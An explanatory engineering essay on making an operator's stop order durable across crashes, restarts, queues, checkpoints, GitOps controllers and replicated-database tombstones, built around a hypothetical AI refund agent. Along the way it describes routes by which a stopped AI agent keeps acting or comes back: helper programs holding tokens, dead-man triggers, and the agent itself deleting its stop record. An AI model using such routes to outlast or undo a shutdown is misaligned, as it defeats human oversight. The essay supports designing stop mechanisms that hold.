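# Recording shutdown as durable state that every recovery path must check

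## Why stopped software starts again

A durable stop is an order to halt software that remains in force after processes crash, machines reboot and databases are restored from backup. Most software that runs unattended has no durable stop. Designers have spent decades making such software recover from failure without human help, and its recovery mechanisms will often restart a program that an operator has killed as readily as one that has crashed. The program might be a faulty billing job, a compromised server or an AI agent, which uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software. Killing the program ends a process, which is one running instance of it. The unfinished work remains in queues, databases and logs, where another process can pick it up.

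The obvious remedy is a *stop record*, a durable entry that marks a named scope of work as forbidden to act until someone with authority records a restart. A *recovery path* is any mechanism that can start or continue work without a new human decision. One program can easily have half a dozen recovery paths, written by different people at different layers, and a stop record has no effect on a path that doesn't read it.

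### How automatic recovery works

The simplest recovery path is a *supervisor*, a program that starts other processes and restarts them when they exit. *Supervisor Behaviour*, a guide to supervisors in the Erlang programming language, describes the basic idea as keeping child processes alive. By default, an Erlang supervisor restarts a child process no matter how it ended.

*Replicas* are copies of a program that run side by side so that losing one does not interrupt the service. Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a cluster of machines, stores a target number of replicas for each workload and creates a replacement whenever the actual number falls below it. If a machine has failed, the replacement starts on another.

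A durable queue keeps a job whatever happens to the process working on it. When a worker takes a job from Amazon's queue service, the queue hides the job for a period called the visibility timeout, which is 30 seconds by default according to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*. If the worker doesn't delete the job within that period, for example because it died halfway, the job reappears and any other worker can take it.

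A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a program's state that the program can later resume from. LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents, can write one after every round of steps, recording the conversation, the intermediate results and the steps due next. When LangGraph resumes, it keeps everything up to the checkpoint and runs the later steps again, including calls to the language model and to outside tools (Wu, Li and colleagues, *Safe to Resume?*, 2026).

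*Durable execution* logs each completed step so that a new process can replay the log and continue after a crash. Temporal, a durable execution engine, keeps an append-only history of every step and rebuilds a workflow by replaying it (*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents*, 2026). Hosted AI agents recover in a similar way. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes a harness (the loop that calls the model and passes on its tool calls) that holds nothing that needs to survive a crash. When one harness fails, a new one starts, fetches the session's event log from storage outside the harness, and resumes from the last event.

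In each of these cases, software restarts because something is missing: a process has gone, the count is one short, or a deletion or log entry never arrived. An absence usually means a fault, so it is sensible to treat it as something to repair. But an absence looks the same whether a fault or an operator's decision caused it.

### Crash-only software

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) made this a design principle. Crash-only software stops only by crashing and starts only by running its recovery procedure (stop=crash, start=recover). Since no program can avoid every crash, each must be ready for one, and a program that is ready has little need for a separate clean shutdown. A clean shutdown can even be slower. A Red Hat 8 machine took 104 seconds to reboot cleanly and 75 seconds to come back from a crash. Recovery code also runs at every start, so its bugs are more likely to be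 found.

In Candea and Fox's crash-only design, the off switch sits outside the program and uses none of its code. Their example is `kill -9`, the Unix command that sends SIGKILL, a signal a process cannot catch or ignore. It is a very effective way to end a process, but it does nothing to prevent a restart. In their architecture, a component that waits too long for a reply reports the unresponsive component to a recovery agent. The agent can kill and restart that component even if it only suspects a failure, because restarts are quick. The kill is then the first half of a restart, and neither of the design's equations, "stop=crash" and "start=recover", includes a way to keep a program stopped.

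That was reasonable for the Internet services they had in mind, which handled short requests. Most of those requests had to be *idempotent*, meaning that repeating one leaves the same result as making it once. Candea and Fox conceded that some applications could not meet this condition. A payment request meets it only if the payment service recognises duplicates.

On Linux, a kill and a crash already look alike at the level of the operating system. When a process ends, its parent collects a status. According to *wait(2)* in the Linux man-pages, the status can contain the dead process's own identifiers and either an exit code, if the process ended by itself, or the number of the signal that killed it. It does not include who sent the signal or why. A SIGKILL sent by an operator and one sent by a kernel that has run out of memory both appear as signal 9. A supervisor on another machine has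 even less information, because it stops hearing from the process whether the process was killed, the power was cut or a cable broke.

Some supervisors treat a stop differently if they carried it out themselves. systemd, the usual supervisor on Linux, leaves a service down after an operator stops it with systemd's own command. But under the recommended setting for long-running services, it restarts a service that was killed with SIGKILL, by default after 100 milliseconds. Even using systemd's command blocks only one recovery path, because the queue and the replicas on other machines have no record of the stop.

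### The refund agent

Suppose a shop runs an AI agent that reads customers' complaints and pays refunds. One copy runs on each of three hosts, A, B and C, under that host's supervisor. The copies take jobs from a durable queue with a 30-second visibility timeout. They save checkpoints to a shared database, most recently at 11:58, and the database is backed up nightly at 02:00. To pay a refund, a copy calls an outside payment service and presents an access token, which is valid for 60 minutes. The current token was issued at 11:40.

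At 11:59 the copy of the agent on host A pays a customer €40. At 11:59:50 it takes job 4417, an €80 refund. An operator has noticed that the agent is approving refunds it should refuse. At 12:00:00 she orders the whole agent to stop and kills the process on host A, the one on her screen. Even so, the payment service pays out a refund at 12:05. Any of the following could be the cause.

The supervisor on host A detects that signal 9 killed the agent's process and starts a new one. With systemd's default delay, the agent is running again a tenth of a second after the operator killed it, and at 12:05 it is working through the queue as before.

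The copies on B and C never received a signal, so they are still healthy and need no recovery. If Kubernetes manages the hosts, it also detects that only two of the three configured copies are running and creates another, possibly on a machine the operator has never looked at.

Job 4417 reappears in the queue at 12:00:20 because the killed process never deleted it. Host B takes the job, the language model processes the complaint, and the €80 refund goes out. Killing the process moved the refund to another host and delayed it slightly, but didn't stop it.

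The new process on host A loads the 11:58 checkpoint, in which the €40 refund is still to be paid. Wu and colleagues describe the state after such a rollback as a mixture in which the saved parts return to their condition at the checkpoint, the unsaved parts are in whatever condition they happen to be, and the outside world stays as it is now. The agent's records therefore end at 11:58 while the bank's ledger runs to 12:05, so the agent pays the €40 again. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism in the systems they reviewed that ties arbitrary outside actions to checkpoints. Durable execution reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. If the process dies after the payment goes through but before the log entry is safely stored, replay finds no result for that step and runs it again. *Nexus* (2026) reports that in Dapr Workflow, another durable execution engine, functions that do external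 work can run more than once, so its documentation recommends making them idempotent.

The 02:00 backup takes longer to have an effect and can do more harm. Say the database fails at 12:03 and an automatic script restores the latest backup. Refunds that were pending at 02:00 are pending again, including those the agent paid during the morning. The restore also erases anything the operator wrote to the database at noon, such as a note that the agent is stopped.

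Work that an agent started can also continue after the agent is stopped. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that an agent may have delegated tasks, scheduled later ones or launched programs that run without it. The refund agent might have started a helper program to send a batch of payments. The helper holds a copy of the access token, which is valid until 12:40, and a payment service that checks only the token will accept it until then. Lu also describes a worse arrangement, in which a program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so killing the agent triggers the task.

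Last, a request may have left the host before the shutdown. Host A could have sent a payment request at 11:59:59 to a network proxy that keeps retrying until the payment service answers at 12:05. No part of the agent needs to be running by then.

### Two guarantees

These cases fall under two promises that an operator might want from a stop, and both promises depend on what counts as acting. An *effect* is an externally visible action that the program cannot take back alone, such as a payment or a sent e-mail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places the effect at the commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke the action alone. For a payment, that point is the request that captures the money, and earlier computation does not count. A *protected resource* is a service or store that accepts effects and can refuse them, in this case the payment service.

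The first promise, the effect guarantee, is that once the system has acknowledged the stop, no protected resource accepts an effect from the stopped work. The second, the restart guarantee, is that no recovery path starts the work again before an authorised restart.

Either guarantee can hold while the other fails. Suppose the payment service begins refusing every request from the refund agent at noon, whatever token it carries. No refunds go out, so the effect guarantee holds. But the supervisor on host A has still restarted the agent, which takes jobs, pays for language-model calls and perhaps marks genuine refunds as failed. The restart guarantee has failed, and only the block at the payment service prevents refunds. If a colleague lifts that block at 12:30 to fix an unrelated problem, refunds resume within seconds.

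Suppose the operator has shut down all three copies, disabled their supervisors and paused the queue. Nothing starts again, so the restart guarantee holds. But the helper program is still running and the proxy is still retrying. Either can cause a refund to be paid at 12:05, so the effect guarantee fails even though no recovery path has run.

The effect guarantee applies only after the system acknowledges the stop. If the system reports success at 12:00:00 while a payment request is in transit, it breaks the guarantee when the payment lands at 12:00:02. The same payment does not break the guarantee if the system waits for the payment service to confirm the block and reports success at 12:00:04. The operator has to wait longer for an accurate report.

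Khan's fourth rule for agent frameworks is close to the effect guarantee: after the caller observes a cancellation or timeout, the run must have no further effects. (Khan tested six frameworks, and none provided all the stop guarantees it implied.) But the rule applies to a *run*, and a fresh process that takes job 4417 from the queue could count as a new one. This is a good reason for a stop record to name the work, such as "all refunds by this agent", rather than a process on host A.

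Zhang and Liu (2026) explain the reasoning behind the restart guarantee in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*. They argue that a saved state is not by itself permission to continue from it. In their scheme, a recovery system must either approve a particular checkpoint together with a particular next action or withhold automatic continuation, and a justified refusal counts as correct behaviour. Approval depends on the evidence and rules in force at the time of recovery, so the 11:58 checkpoint can be intact and still offer no permitted way forward at 12:05. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules in advance in their experiments, which leaves open how a stop ordered at noon gets into the rules that every recovery path applies. For a restart to be authorised, Lu asks for a checked configuration and a review of any saved state that the restarted work will use.

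Existing mechanisms help with one guarantee or the other, though several were built for other purposes. A *lease* is a permission that expires at a set time unless its holder renews it. An *epoch* is a number that only increases and identifies one authorised period of operation. A *fencing token* is an increasing number attached to each request so that a protected resource can refuse requests from an earlier holder. A *tombstone* is a marker that a database keeps in place of a deleted item so that old copies are not mistaken for new ones. A *poison pill* is a message that instructs the receiving process to terminate.

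Software must also read the stop record correctly. At 12:00:02 the copy on host C might query a database replica that lags a few seconds behind and find the agent still listed as running. This is a *stale read*, which returns an older value than the latest committed one. A *linearizable read* avoids this by reflecting every write completed before the read began. If the database does not answer, the copy on host C can carry on or *fail closed*, which means refusing to act when it cannot read the stop record. These measures do not stop the helper program on host A, which reads no record before it sends a payment. The helper violates *complete mediation*, the requirement that every effect pass through a check.

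## Persisted stop flags and the supervisors that read them

The simplest stop record is a flag on disk that a supervisor reads before it starts a program. Docker, which runs programs in isolated environments called containers, keeps one for every container. systemd and Kubernetes have their own versions. All three work in the ordinary case, but in each there are cases where a stopped program can start again.

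### The fields of a stop record

A yes-or-no flag is enough to keep a program down, but someone who finds it a week later can't learn from it who ordered the stop, why, or whether it still applies. A fuller record has six fields. At noon the operator of the refund agent might write this one:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Refund agent on all hosts, with anything it started | Names the work that must not run |
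| Epoch | 7 | Identifies the authorised period that the stop ends |
| Time | 12:00:00 | Places the stop in the incident log |
| Issuer | The operator, by name | Separates a human order from an automatic one |
| Reason | Approves refunds it should refuse | States what someone must fix before a restart |
| May clear | Operators on duty, never the agent | Limits who can lift the stop |

The scope is the easiest field to get wrong. A process number is too narrow because a replacement process gets a new one. "All refunds" is too broad because it also stops the shop's staff from paying refunds by hand. The time is mainly for people to read. Programs should compare epochs, because clocks on different machines differ.

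Two people may stop the same work for different reasons. For example, the operator may stop it because of the bad approvals, and a security engineer because of a leaked token. Each stop order needs its own entry, and the agent may run only when no open entry covers it. With one shared flag, the first person to resolve their problem would lift both stops.

### Write, sync, acknowledge, kill

The stop command should write the record, force it to disk, confirm the stop to the operator, and only then kill the process. Forcing is a separate step because an operating system normally reports a write as complete once the data is in memory, where a power cut can still erase it. On Linux, a program calls `fsync` to wait until the storage device reports that it has the data. For the refund agent, that device belongs to a store that all three hosts read, because a file on host A would have no effect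 on hosts B and C.

This acknowledgement means only that the stop will survive a crash, which the restart guarantee requires. The effect guarantee does not hold until the payment service confirms its block.

The order matters because the machine can crash between any two steps.

| Order of steps | Moment of the crash | After the reboot |
|---|---|---|
| Write, sync, acknowledge, kill | Before the sync finishes | The record may be missing and the agent may run. The operator has no acknowledgement, so she repeats the order. |
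| Write, sync, acknowledge, kill | After the sync, before the acknowledgement | The agent stays down. The operator repeats the order, which changes nothing. |
| Write, sync, acknowledge, kill | After the acknowledgement, before the kill | The agent stays down, because the supervisor finds the record at boot. |
| Kill, then write | Between the two | There is no record, so the supervisor starts the agent. The operator saw the process die. |
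| Write, acknowledge, then sync | Before the sync finishes | The record may be missing and the agent may run. The operator has an acknowledgement and has gone to lunch. |

With the recommended order, the worst outcome is that the agent is still running and the operator has no reason to think it has stopped. The other two orders can leave the agent running while the operator believes she stopped it.

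Killing the process before recording the stop can fail even without a crash. A fast supervisor can check for a record, find none and launch a new copy before the stop command has finished writing it.

The right order is not enough if the stop command crashes after the acknowledgement but the machine stays up, because the agent keeps running despite a valid stop record. A supervisor that reads the record only before a start will never detect this. The supervisor also has to compare the record with the running processes periodically and kill any that the record covers.

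### When the record is missing or unreadable

A supervisor that looks for a stop record may find none, or may be unable to read it. Its designers need to decide in advance what it does in each case, or its behavior will be an accident of the code. Docker, for example, is written in Go, where a boolean field missing from a saved file normally loads as false, so a missing stop flag would be read as "not stopped".

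If a supervisor treats a missing record as permission to run, anything that deletes the record also lifts the stop, including an automatic restore from a backup made before the stop. If it treats a missing record as a reason to stay down, a new installation won't start until someone writes an entry that permits it. This extra step is minor, and a record should always exist afterward, so a missing one is a sign of damage.

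When the record can't be read, usually because of a network or database fault, the right default depends on what the program does. The refund agent should fail closed, because the shop can pay the refund tomorrow. A program that runs a cooling pump might be safer left on. For devices that protect people from moving parts, the European Union's machinery law, Regulation 2023/1230, requires that the parts stop or be unable to start if a component of the device is absent or fails.

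### Docker's flag

A Docker user can give each container a restart policy, which determines whether it restarts automatically. Docker's *Start containers automatically* lists two policies that differ only in how they treat a container that a user has stopped. Under `always`, the container stays down until the Docker daemon (the background program that manages containers) restarts, and then it starts again. Under `unless-stopped`, it stays down even after the daemon restarts. The daemon restarts whenever the machine does.

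*Add unless-stopped restart policy* (Tiigi) introduced the `unless-stopped` policy and a saved field named `HasBeenManuallyStopped`. Its test starts one container under `always` and one under `unless-stopped`, stops both, and restarts the daemon. Only the `always` container must then be running. The test then starts the `unless-stopped` container manually, restarts the daemon again, and expects both to be running. The daemon sets the field under either policy, but the startup check for `always` doesn't read it, so an operator's stop order can be saved to disk and still have no effect.

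Apache Mesos, which distributes tasks across a cluster of machines, has an unresolved bug of this kind. It occurs when a user runs a task in a container with Docker's `always` restart policy. When the task completes, the container stops, and Docker doesn't restart it because it treats the stop as manual. But if the Docker daemon later restarts, perhaps because the host rebooted, the container starts again even though its task is done.

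Whether a stop persists in Docker depends on the restart policy, which somebody set earlier, probably with crashes in mind. An operator who runs `docker stop` sees the same response whichever policy is set.

Docker's developers have also had to correct when the daemon sets and clears the flag. Until *fix unless-stopped unexpected behavior* (Deng, 2017), an automatic restart cleared the flag, so a container that kept crashing could lose a stop order that arrived between two crashes. Deng's version sets the flag when the daemon handles the kill request and no longer clears it on an automatic restart. The test now includes a container that exits as soon as it starts.

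Recent code from Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, follows the safe order. The daemon sets the flag, saves the container's state, and then sends the signal. If the save fails, the daemon logs a warning and sends the signal anyway. Killing the program is still right when the disk is full, but the command can report success while the only copy of the flag is in the daemon's memory. The daemon tries to save the state again when the container exits. If that also fails, a reboot erases the flag.

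The same code causes the opposite error, because it sets the flag for every signal. `docker kill` can also send signals that don't terminate the process, such as SIGHUP, which makes many programs reload their configuration, and SIGQUIT, which makes Java programs print a diagnostic trace. *docker kill prevents containers with unless-stopped restart policy to be started* (Moby issue 47792 on GitHub) describes the result. The container keeps running and `docker inspect` shows no change, but the container doesn't start after the next reboot.

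Podman, a similar tool, has a related bug. Rodák reports in *podman-restart.service stop containers when systemd service is running* that one of Podman's own services stops every container that is due to start at the next boot. An `unless-stopped` container then stays down, as if a user had stopped it. Docker doesn't set the flag while its own daemon is shutting down, which avoids the problem in that case. An issuer field would be a more general solution, since a supervisor could then ignore stops that came from a shutdown script.

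### Three levels of off in systemd

Fedora Magazine's *systemd* describes three levels of "off" for a service. `systemctl stop` ends the service now but saves no record of the stop, so a service that normally starts at boot will start at the next one. `systemctl disable` removes the links that start the service at boot. It doesn't end a running process, and systemd will still start a disabled service if another service depends on it. `systemctl mask` links the service's name to `/dev/null` in a directory that survives reboots. After that, systemd won't start the service even if another service depends on it or an administrator tries to start it manually. The administrator gets an error message that the unit is masked.

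Only a mask qualifies as a stop record, because systemd won't start a masked service by any route. According to *systemctl(1)*, running `enable` on a masked service produces an error, so a deployment script that re-enables everything can't lift the mask by accident. Both `stop` and `disable` print a warning that names anything that can still trigger the service, so the operator learns at once which recovery paths are still open.

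Masking doesn't end a running process, so the operator should mask the service first and then stop it, following the same write-then-kill order. The mask doesn't record who issued it or why, and it covers only one host, so she has to repeat it on B and C.

It also covers only systemd. Docker's documentation warns against combining its restart policies with a process manager such as systemd because the two conflict. One such conflict could occur when a systemd service launches a container with `docker start`, which clears Docker's record of an earlier stop.

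### Children of an Erlang supervisor

An Erlang supervisor keeps its list of children in memory. A program can call `terminate_child` to end one of them and leave it down. According to the current documentation, *supervisor behaviour (stdlib v8.0.4)*, unless the child is temporary, the supervisor keeps the child's specification (the instructions for starting it) and can restart it later.

Under the `one_for_all` strategy, a supervisor can automatically restart a child that the operator stopped. When another child crashes, the supervisor ends all the others and then starts every child on its list, which still includes the one the operator terminated.

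The supervisor itself can also terminate. By default, it terminates all its children and then itself if it makes more than one restart within five seconds. If a supervisor above it restarts it, the restarted supervisor calls `init` to get a fresh list of children. A child on that list starts again even if the operator had removed its specification with `delete_child`, because the deletion changed only the old supervisor's memory.

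The child's start function is a good place to check the stop record, because the supervisor calls it on all of these routes. The function can read the record from disk and return `ignore` if the record covers the child. The supervisor then continues without starting a process.

### A replica count of zero

To stop a workload in Kubernetes, an operator sets its desired number of replicas to zero. This records that no replicas should be running, whereas if the operator only killed the replicas, Kubernetes would replace them.

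The weakness is that other software writes to the same number. The Kubernetes autoscaler adjusts the count to match demand, checking every 15 seconds by default. However, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* says that if the desired count is zero and the autoscaler's minimum is above zero, the autoscaler leaves the workload alone until someone manually changes either number. Kubernetes' *KEP-2021*, a design document, explains that this worked because the autoscaler could never set the count to zero itself, so a zero had to come from somewhere else.

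Kubernetes (2026) announced that, as of version 1.37, the autoscaler can now scale an idle workload down to zero and start it again when jobs arrive, without an add-on or an experimental setting. Because a count of zero no longer showed whether the autoscaler had made the reduction, the autoscaler now records a condition named `ScaledToZero` when it does so. It restarts a workload from zero only if that condition is present.

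The default for a missing record is therefore "stopped". The design document describes an accepted drawback of this default: after a downgrade to an older version, workloads that were only idle can stay at zero until someone scales them up.

But only the automatic stop is recorded, not the human one. Suppose the autoscaler's minimum for the refund agent is zero, and it took the agent down at 11:50 because the queue was empty. At noon the operator sets the count to zero. The count is already zero, so her command changes nothing and the condition remains. When the next complaint arrives, the autoscaler restarts the agent. This scenario follows from the published rules and isn't a reported incident. *KEP-2021* does raise the possibility of an explicit pause feature.

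### When Git restores the old count

GitOps is the practice of keeping a cluster's configuration in a Git repository and running a controller that makes the cluster match it. Such a controller treats a manual scale-down as a discrepancy to repair. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes a case in which the repository sets a replica count of 2, an autoscaler raises the live count to 5, and Flux, a GitOps controller, resets it to 2. If an operator scaled the same workload to zero, Flux would also reset it to 2 at the next check. In the sample configuration, checks are ten minutes apart.

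Argo CD, another GitOps controller, intervenes less by default. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, it leaves live changes alone unless a team turns on self-healing, which re-applies the Git version after five seconds by default. Without self-healing, a team that uses automatic syncing and keeps the count in Git should still expect the next commit, even an unrelated one, to bring the agent back.

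In August 2026 Flux added rules that exempt chosen fields from correction. If the replica count is exempt, Flux preserves a value set by hand, so a manual zero survives. But an operator can then no longer stop the agent by committing a zero to Git, because the cluster ignores it. And if someone deletes the workload and Flux recreates it, Flux takes the starting count from Git, which may well be 2.

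The same conflict arose at GitLab when administrators scaled components down by hand during backups and restores. The GitLab operator, a program that manages GitLab on Kubernetes, would scale them back up. *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero* changed the operator to leave a manually set replica count of zero in place.

All of these controllers have to infer a stop from a number that also serves another purpose. A separate stop field would be better, one that no autoscaler or deployment tool writes and that every controller reads before it sets a count. Without such a field, the operator has to change the desired state at its source. For a cluster managed by Flux with no exemption, that means committing a count of zero to the repository.

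### Clearing a stop

Eventually someone has to clear the stop flag. The stopped program must not be able to clear it, and clearing it must not start anything.

If the stop record is in the same database as the refund agent's checkpoints, and the agent's account can write to every table, a faulty clean-up routine could delete the record. The language model could also delete it if it found the record while investigating why a job would not finish. The agent's account should be able to read the record but not change it. The agent should also have no indirect way to clear a stop. For example, a helper program that can send commands to the Docker daemon can run `docker start`, which clears Docker's stop flag. In Moby's current code, the daemon also clears the flag when it detects that something other than Docker has started the container.

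Docker breaks the second rule by design, since a user clears a container's flag by starting the container. Kubernetes does much the same, because raising the replica count from zero to three both lifts the stop and launches three copies. systemd separates clearing the stop from starting the service, so `systemctl unmask` removes the link but the service stays down until something starts it.

Separate commands are not enough if a supervisor keeps checking for a stop record and starts the agent whenever it finds none, because clearing the record would then restart the agent within seconds. The solution is a third state between stopped and running. When an authorised person clears the stop, the record changes from "stopped" to "released", but the work may not run until someone records a restart, which opens epoch 8. In the meantime the operator can check the queue and the 11:58 checkpoint, and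 find out whether the customer has already received the €40. The old entry should stay in the store, with the name of the person who released it, so that nobody confuses a cleared stop with a lost one.

The machinery law makes the same separation. Under Annex III, an emergency-stop command must remain in force after the operator releases the button, until someone specifically overrides it. Resetting the button must not restart the machine "but only permit restarting". As a general rule, a machine may start only when someone deliberately uses a control provided for that purpose, including after a stoppage of any cause. It must not start unexpectedly when power or a network connection returns, the physical equivalent of a reboot. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, much as stopping the refund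 agent has to include stopping its helper program.

The regulation covers machinery, so it is a precedent for the refund agent rather than a legal duty. A typical emergency-stop button latches mechanically and holds a circuit open, so it both stores the stop order and enforces it, whereas a stop record in a database only stores the order.

### Mistaken stops and long outages

A durable stop persists even when it was a mistake. An operator who types the wrong service name can keep that service down across reboots, and automatic recovery will not bring it back. Issue 47792 and the Podman bug are real cases of this problem, since nobody intended a stop in either.

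How much this matters depends on the work. If the refund agent restarts by mistake, it pays out money that the shop may never recover, which is worse than making customers wait after a mistaken stop. For a service that routes emergency calls, an hour of downtime could be worse than most of the faults that would lead someone to stop it. The machinery law similarly allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention if that creates no hazard. Operators therefore need a temporary pause, which recovery is allowed to end, as well as a durable stop. systemd offers both, as `stop` and `mask`, and the operator can choose when she knows what has gone wrong.

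Much of the harm in issue 47792 occurred because nobody could see the flag. If a service refuses to start and its error message shows who issued the stop, when and why, a mistaken stop should take minutes to correct. The same details belong in whatever status command people run first during an outage. An alert can also remind the issuer, perhaps after an hour, that the stop is still in effect.

It is safer to have someone on duty who can always clear a stop than to let the stop expire after that hour. When a stop expires, the agent restarts without a human decision, possibly at three in the morning with the fault still there. If only one manager can clear a stop, a mistaken one lasts until that manager wakes up, and operators will hesitate to order a stop they need.

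## Tombstones in replicated data

After stopping the refund agent, the operator will probably want to delete the bad refunds that are still pending. Suppose the shop's queue stores its jobs in a database with three replicas, R1, R2 and R3, each on its own machine. At noon R3 is offline because of a network fault. The operator deletes job 4417, the €80 refund, and the database removes it from R1 and R2, but R3 still has a copy.

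Replicated databases periodically compare their copies and fill in whatever one of them lacks, because a gap usually means that a replica missed an update. When R3 reconnects, the database finds job 4417 on R3 but not on R1 or R2, so it copies the job back to both. A supervisor that restarts a killed process makes the same error, since it also restores something that somebody removed on purpose.

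### Death certificates

*Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989, a reissue of a 1987 conference paper) described this problem at Xerox. The company's directory service, the Clearinghouse, translated names into machine addresses and ran on several hundred servers, with some entries stored on all of them. To keep the copies in agreement, each server regularly picked another and compared databases with it, a procedure called anti-entropy.

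For every name, a server stored a value and the timestamp of its last update. When two servers had different versions, both kept the one with the larger timestamp. An entry that no longer existed had no timestamp, so another server's copy would always replace it. Demers and colleagues therefore stored each deletion as data. The server replaced the value with a special empty value, NIL, and added the time of the deletion. They called this a death certificate, and later databases call it a tombstone. It spread like any other update, but users of the database saw no entry.

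Say a customer's complaint created job 4417 at 11:52 and the operator deleted it at 12:00. R1 and R2 then hold NIL with the timestamp 12:00, and R3 still holds the refund with the timestamp 11:52. When R3 reconnects, it replaces the job with the tombstone because the tombstone's timestamp is later. The order of arrival makes no difference, so if a delayed copy of the job reaches R1 after the tombstone, R1 discards it. If a manager reinstates the refund at 14:00, her update replaces the tombstone, as it should, because it has a later timestamp.

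The rule depends on accurate clocks. Demers and colleagues warned that if timestamps stray far from real time, the algorithms "work formally but not practically". If the machine that created job 4417 had a clock ten minutes fast, the job would be stamped 12:02 and would override the noon tombstone. Stop records avoid this problem if programs compare epochs instead of timestamps.

### Dormant death certificates

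Tombstones that are never removed eventually fill the available storage. They can also slow reads. Cassandra, a widely used replicated database, may have to read past many tombstones to find live rows. With sample settings from AxonOps, a vendor of Cassandra tools, it logs a warning when a query scans 1,000 tombstones and aborts the query at 100,000. A table of jobs collects tombstones quickly because programs constantly add and delete rows, so a stop record should be in its own table, where tombstones from deleted jobs can't make it unreadable.

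A system can keep each tombstone until every server has received it, but a server that fails permanently then blocks the tombstone's removal until someone takes that server off the membership list. Demers and colleagues found that in a network of several hundred servers, there was a fairly high chance at any moment that one would be unreachable for hours or days. A simpler option is to discard tombstones after a fixed period, such as 30 days, and accept the risk that an older copy of the deleted item turns up later.

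Their own scheme keeps old certificates at only a few servers. Whoever creates a certificate picks *r* servers at random as its retention sites. Every server keeps the certificate for a period τ₁. After that, most servers delete it, but the retention sites keep a dormant copy for a further period τ₂. Dormant copies stay out of routine exchanges because they would otherwise spread back to the servers that had deleted them. If an old copy of the deleted item reaches a retention site, the site reactivates the certificate, which spreads to every server again.

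Compared with keeping every certificate on all *n* servers for a period τ, the same storage allows a dormant period of

τ₂ = (τ − τ₁) × *n* / *r*.

With 300 servers, four retention sites, τ at 30 days and τ₁ at 15 days, the dormant period is (30 − 15) × 300 / 4 = 1,125 days, or about three years.

The retention sites can also fail. By the time half of all servers have failed permanently, the chance that a given certificate has lost all four of its sites is 1 in 16. A more serious failure occurs if the network grows so large that certificates take longer than τ₁ to reach every server. Old copies then meet dormant certificates more and more often, and each reactivation adds traffic, which slows the certificates further, until the network fails. In the simplest form of anti-entropy, in which servers only push updates to others, an update needs roughly log₂ *n* + ln *n* rounds to get from one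 server to all *n*. For 300 servers, that is about 14 rounds, or two weeks at the Clearinghouse's planned rate of one round a night. In practice, most updates also went out by direct mail, which was faster.

### Why a certificate needs two timestamps

Reactivating a certificate by giving it the current time makes it count as new and spread, but can destroy a legitimate update. Suppose the operator deleted job 4417 on 1 March. At 09:00 on 1 June, a manager decides that the customer was owed the €80 after all and reinstates the job on one server. At 09:05, a copy of the original job turns up at a retention site that her update has not yet reached. The site changes the time on its dormant certificate to 09:05 and sends it out. The certificate is now newer than the manager's update, so it deletes the reinstated job on any server that receives both.

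Demers and colleagues avoided this by giving each certificate a second timestamp, the activation timestamp. In the example, the ordinary timestamp stays at 1 March and determines what the certificate cancels. Only the activation timestamp moves to 1 June, and it determines whether the certificate spreads and how long servers keep it. The certificate still cancels the original job, which is older than the deletion, but not the manager's newer update.

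A re-sent stop should likewise keep its original epoch number. A script might send the stop for epoch 7 every hour to make sure all hosts have it. If it stamped each copy with the current epoch, it would stop the agent again soon after someone authorised epoch 8.

### A replica that returns on day 12

Cassandra uses a fixed period called the grace period. According to Apache Cassandra, the default is 864,000 seconds, or ten days, and can be changed per table. *Compaction and Tombstone Lifecycle*, a draft page for Cassandra 6, gives the same default. Suppose the shop uses this default and R3 is offline for more than ten days.

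| Day | R1 and R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store a tombstone for job 4417 | Offline, with the job intact |
| 11 | Purge the tombstone and have no entry for the job | Offline, with the job intact |
| 12 | Receive the job from R3 | Reconnects, and the job spreads |

On day 12, R3 has a job with a timestamp, and the other replicas have no record that would override it. Cassandra treats the job as new data. Its documentation calls such data a zombie. The stop record may not prevent the job from running. If the operator fixed the agent and authorised a restart on day 5, the agent is running legitimately on day 12, so it takes job 4417 from the queue and pays a refund that she deleted eleven days earlier.

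To be safe, a tombstone has to outlast every copy that it might need to cancel. Let *D* be the longest time that a replica can be offline and still rejoin with its old data. Let *I* be the longest time between repairs, in which the replicas compare their contents. A replica that went offline just before the deletion returns within *D*, and a repair brings it the tombstone within a further *I*. The retention period *G* must therefore satisfy

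*G* > *D* + *I*.

AxonOps gives the same rule and pairs the ten-day default with weekly repairs, which allows for an outage of up to three days. R3 was away for at least 11 days, so with weekly repairs the tombstone would have had to last more than 18 days. AxonOps also lists a one-hour grace period with hourly repairs, marked "careful", for tables whose rows change very often, but under its rule this setting allows no time for an outage.

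*D* is hard to predict because the longest outage is usually unplanned. But the shop can enforce it as a limit by wiping any replica that has been offline for longer than *D* and copying the data from a healthy one before it rejoins. DataStax's *How is data deleted?* recommends repairing a replica after it recovers, as well as repairing every table once per grace period. Repairing a recovered replica works only while the tombstone still exists. On day 12, a repair would copy the deleted job to R1 and R2.

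A backup is effectively a replica that has been offline since it was made. For backups, *D* is the age of the oldest one the shop might restore.

### Deleted, or never there

Riak, another replicated database, removes tombstones after three seconds by default, much sooner than Cassandra does. Riak's *Object Deletion Reference* explains the need for tombstones with an example like that of R3. One machine has an object and two others report `not_found`. Either a client deleted the object while the first machine was offline, or a client created it there and it has not yet reached the other two. The data on the machines is the same in both cases, so without a tombstone Riak can't tell whether to delete the object or copy it to the other two. For applications that delete objects and later recreate them under the same name, Riak's documentation recommends the `keep` setting, which preserves tombstones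 indefinitely.

Even with `keep`, a program that reads a deleted object gets `not_found`. A worker that looks up job 4417 before paying it therefore cannot tell whether the operator deleted the job or it never existed. If workers need to know about a cancellation, the application has to store a value they can read, such as a status of "cancelled".

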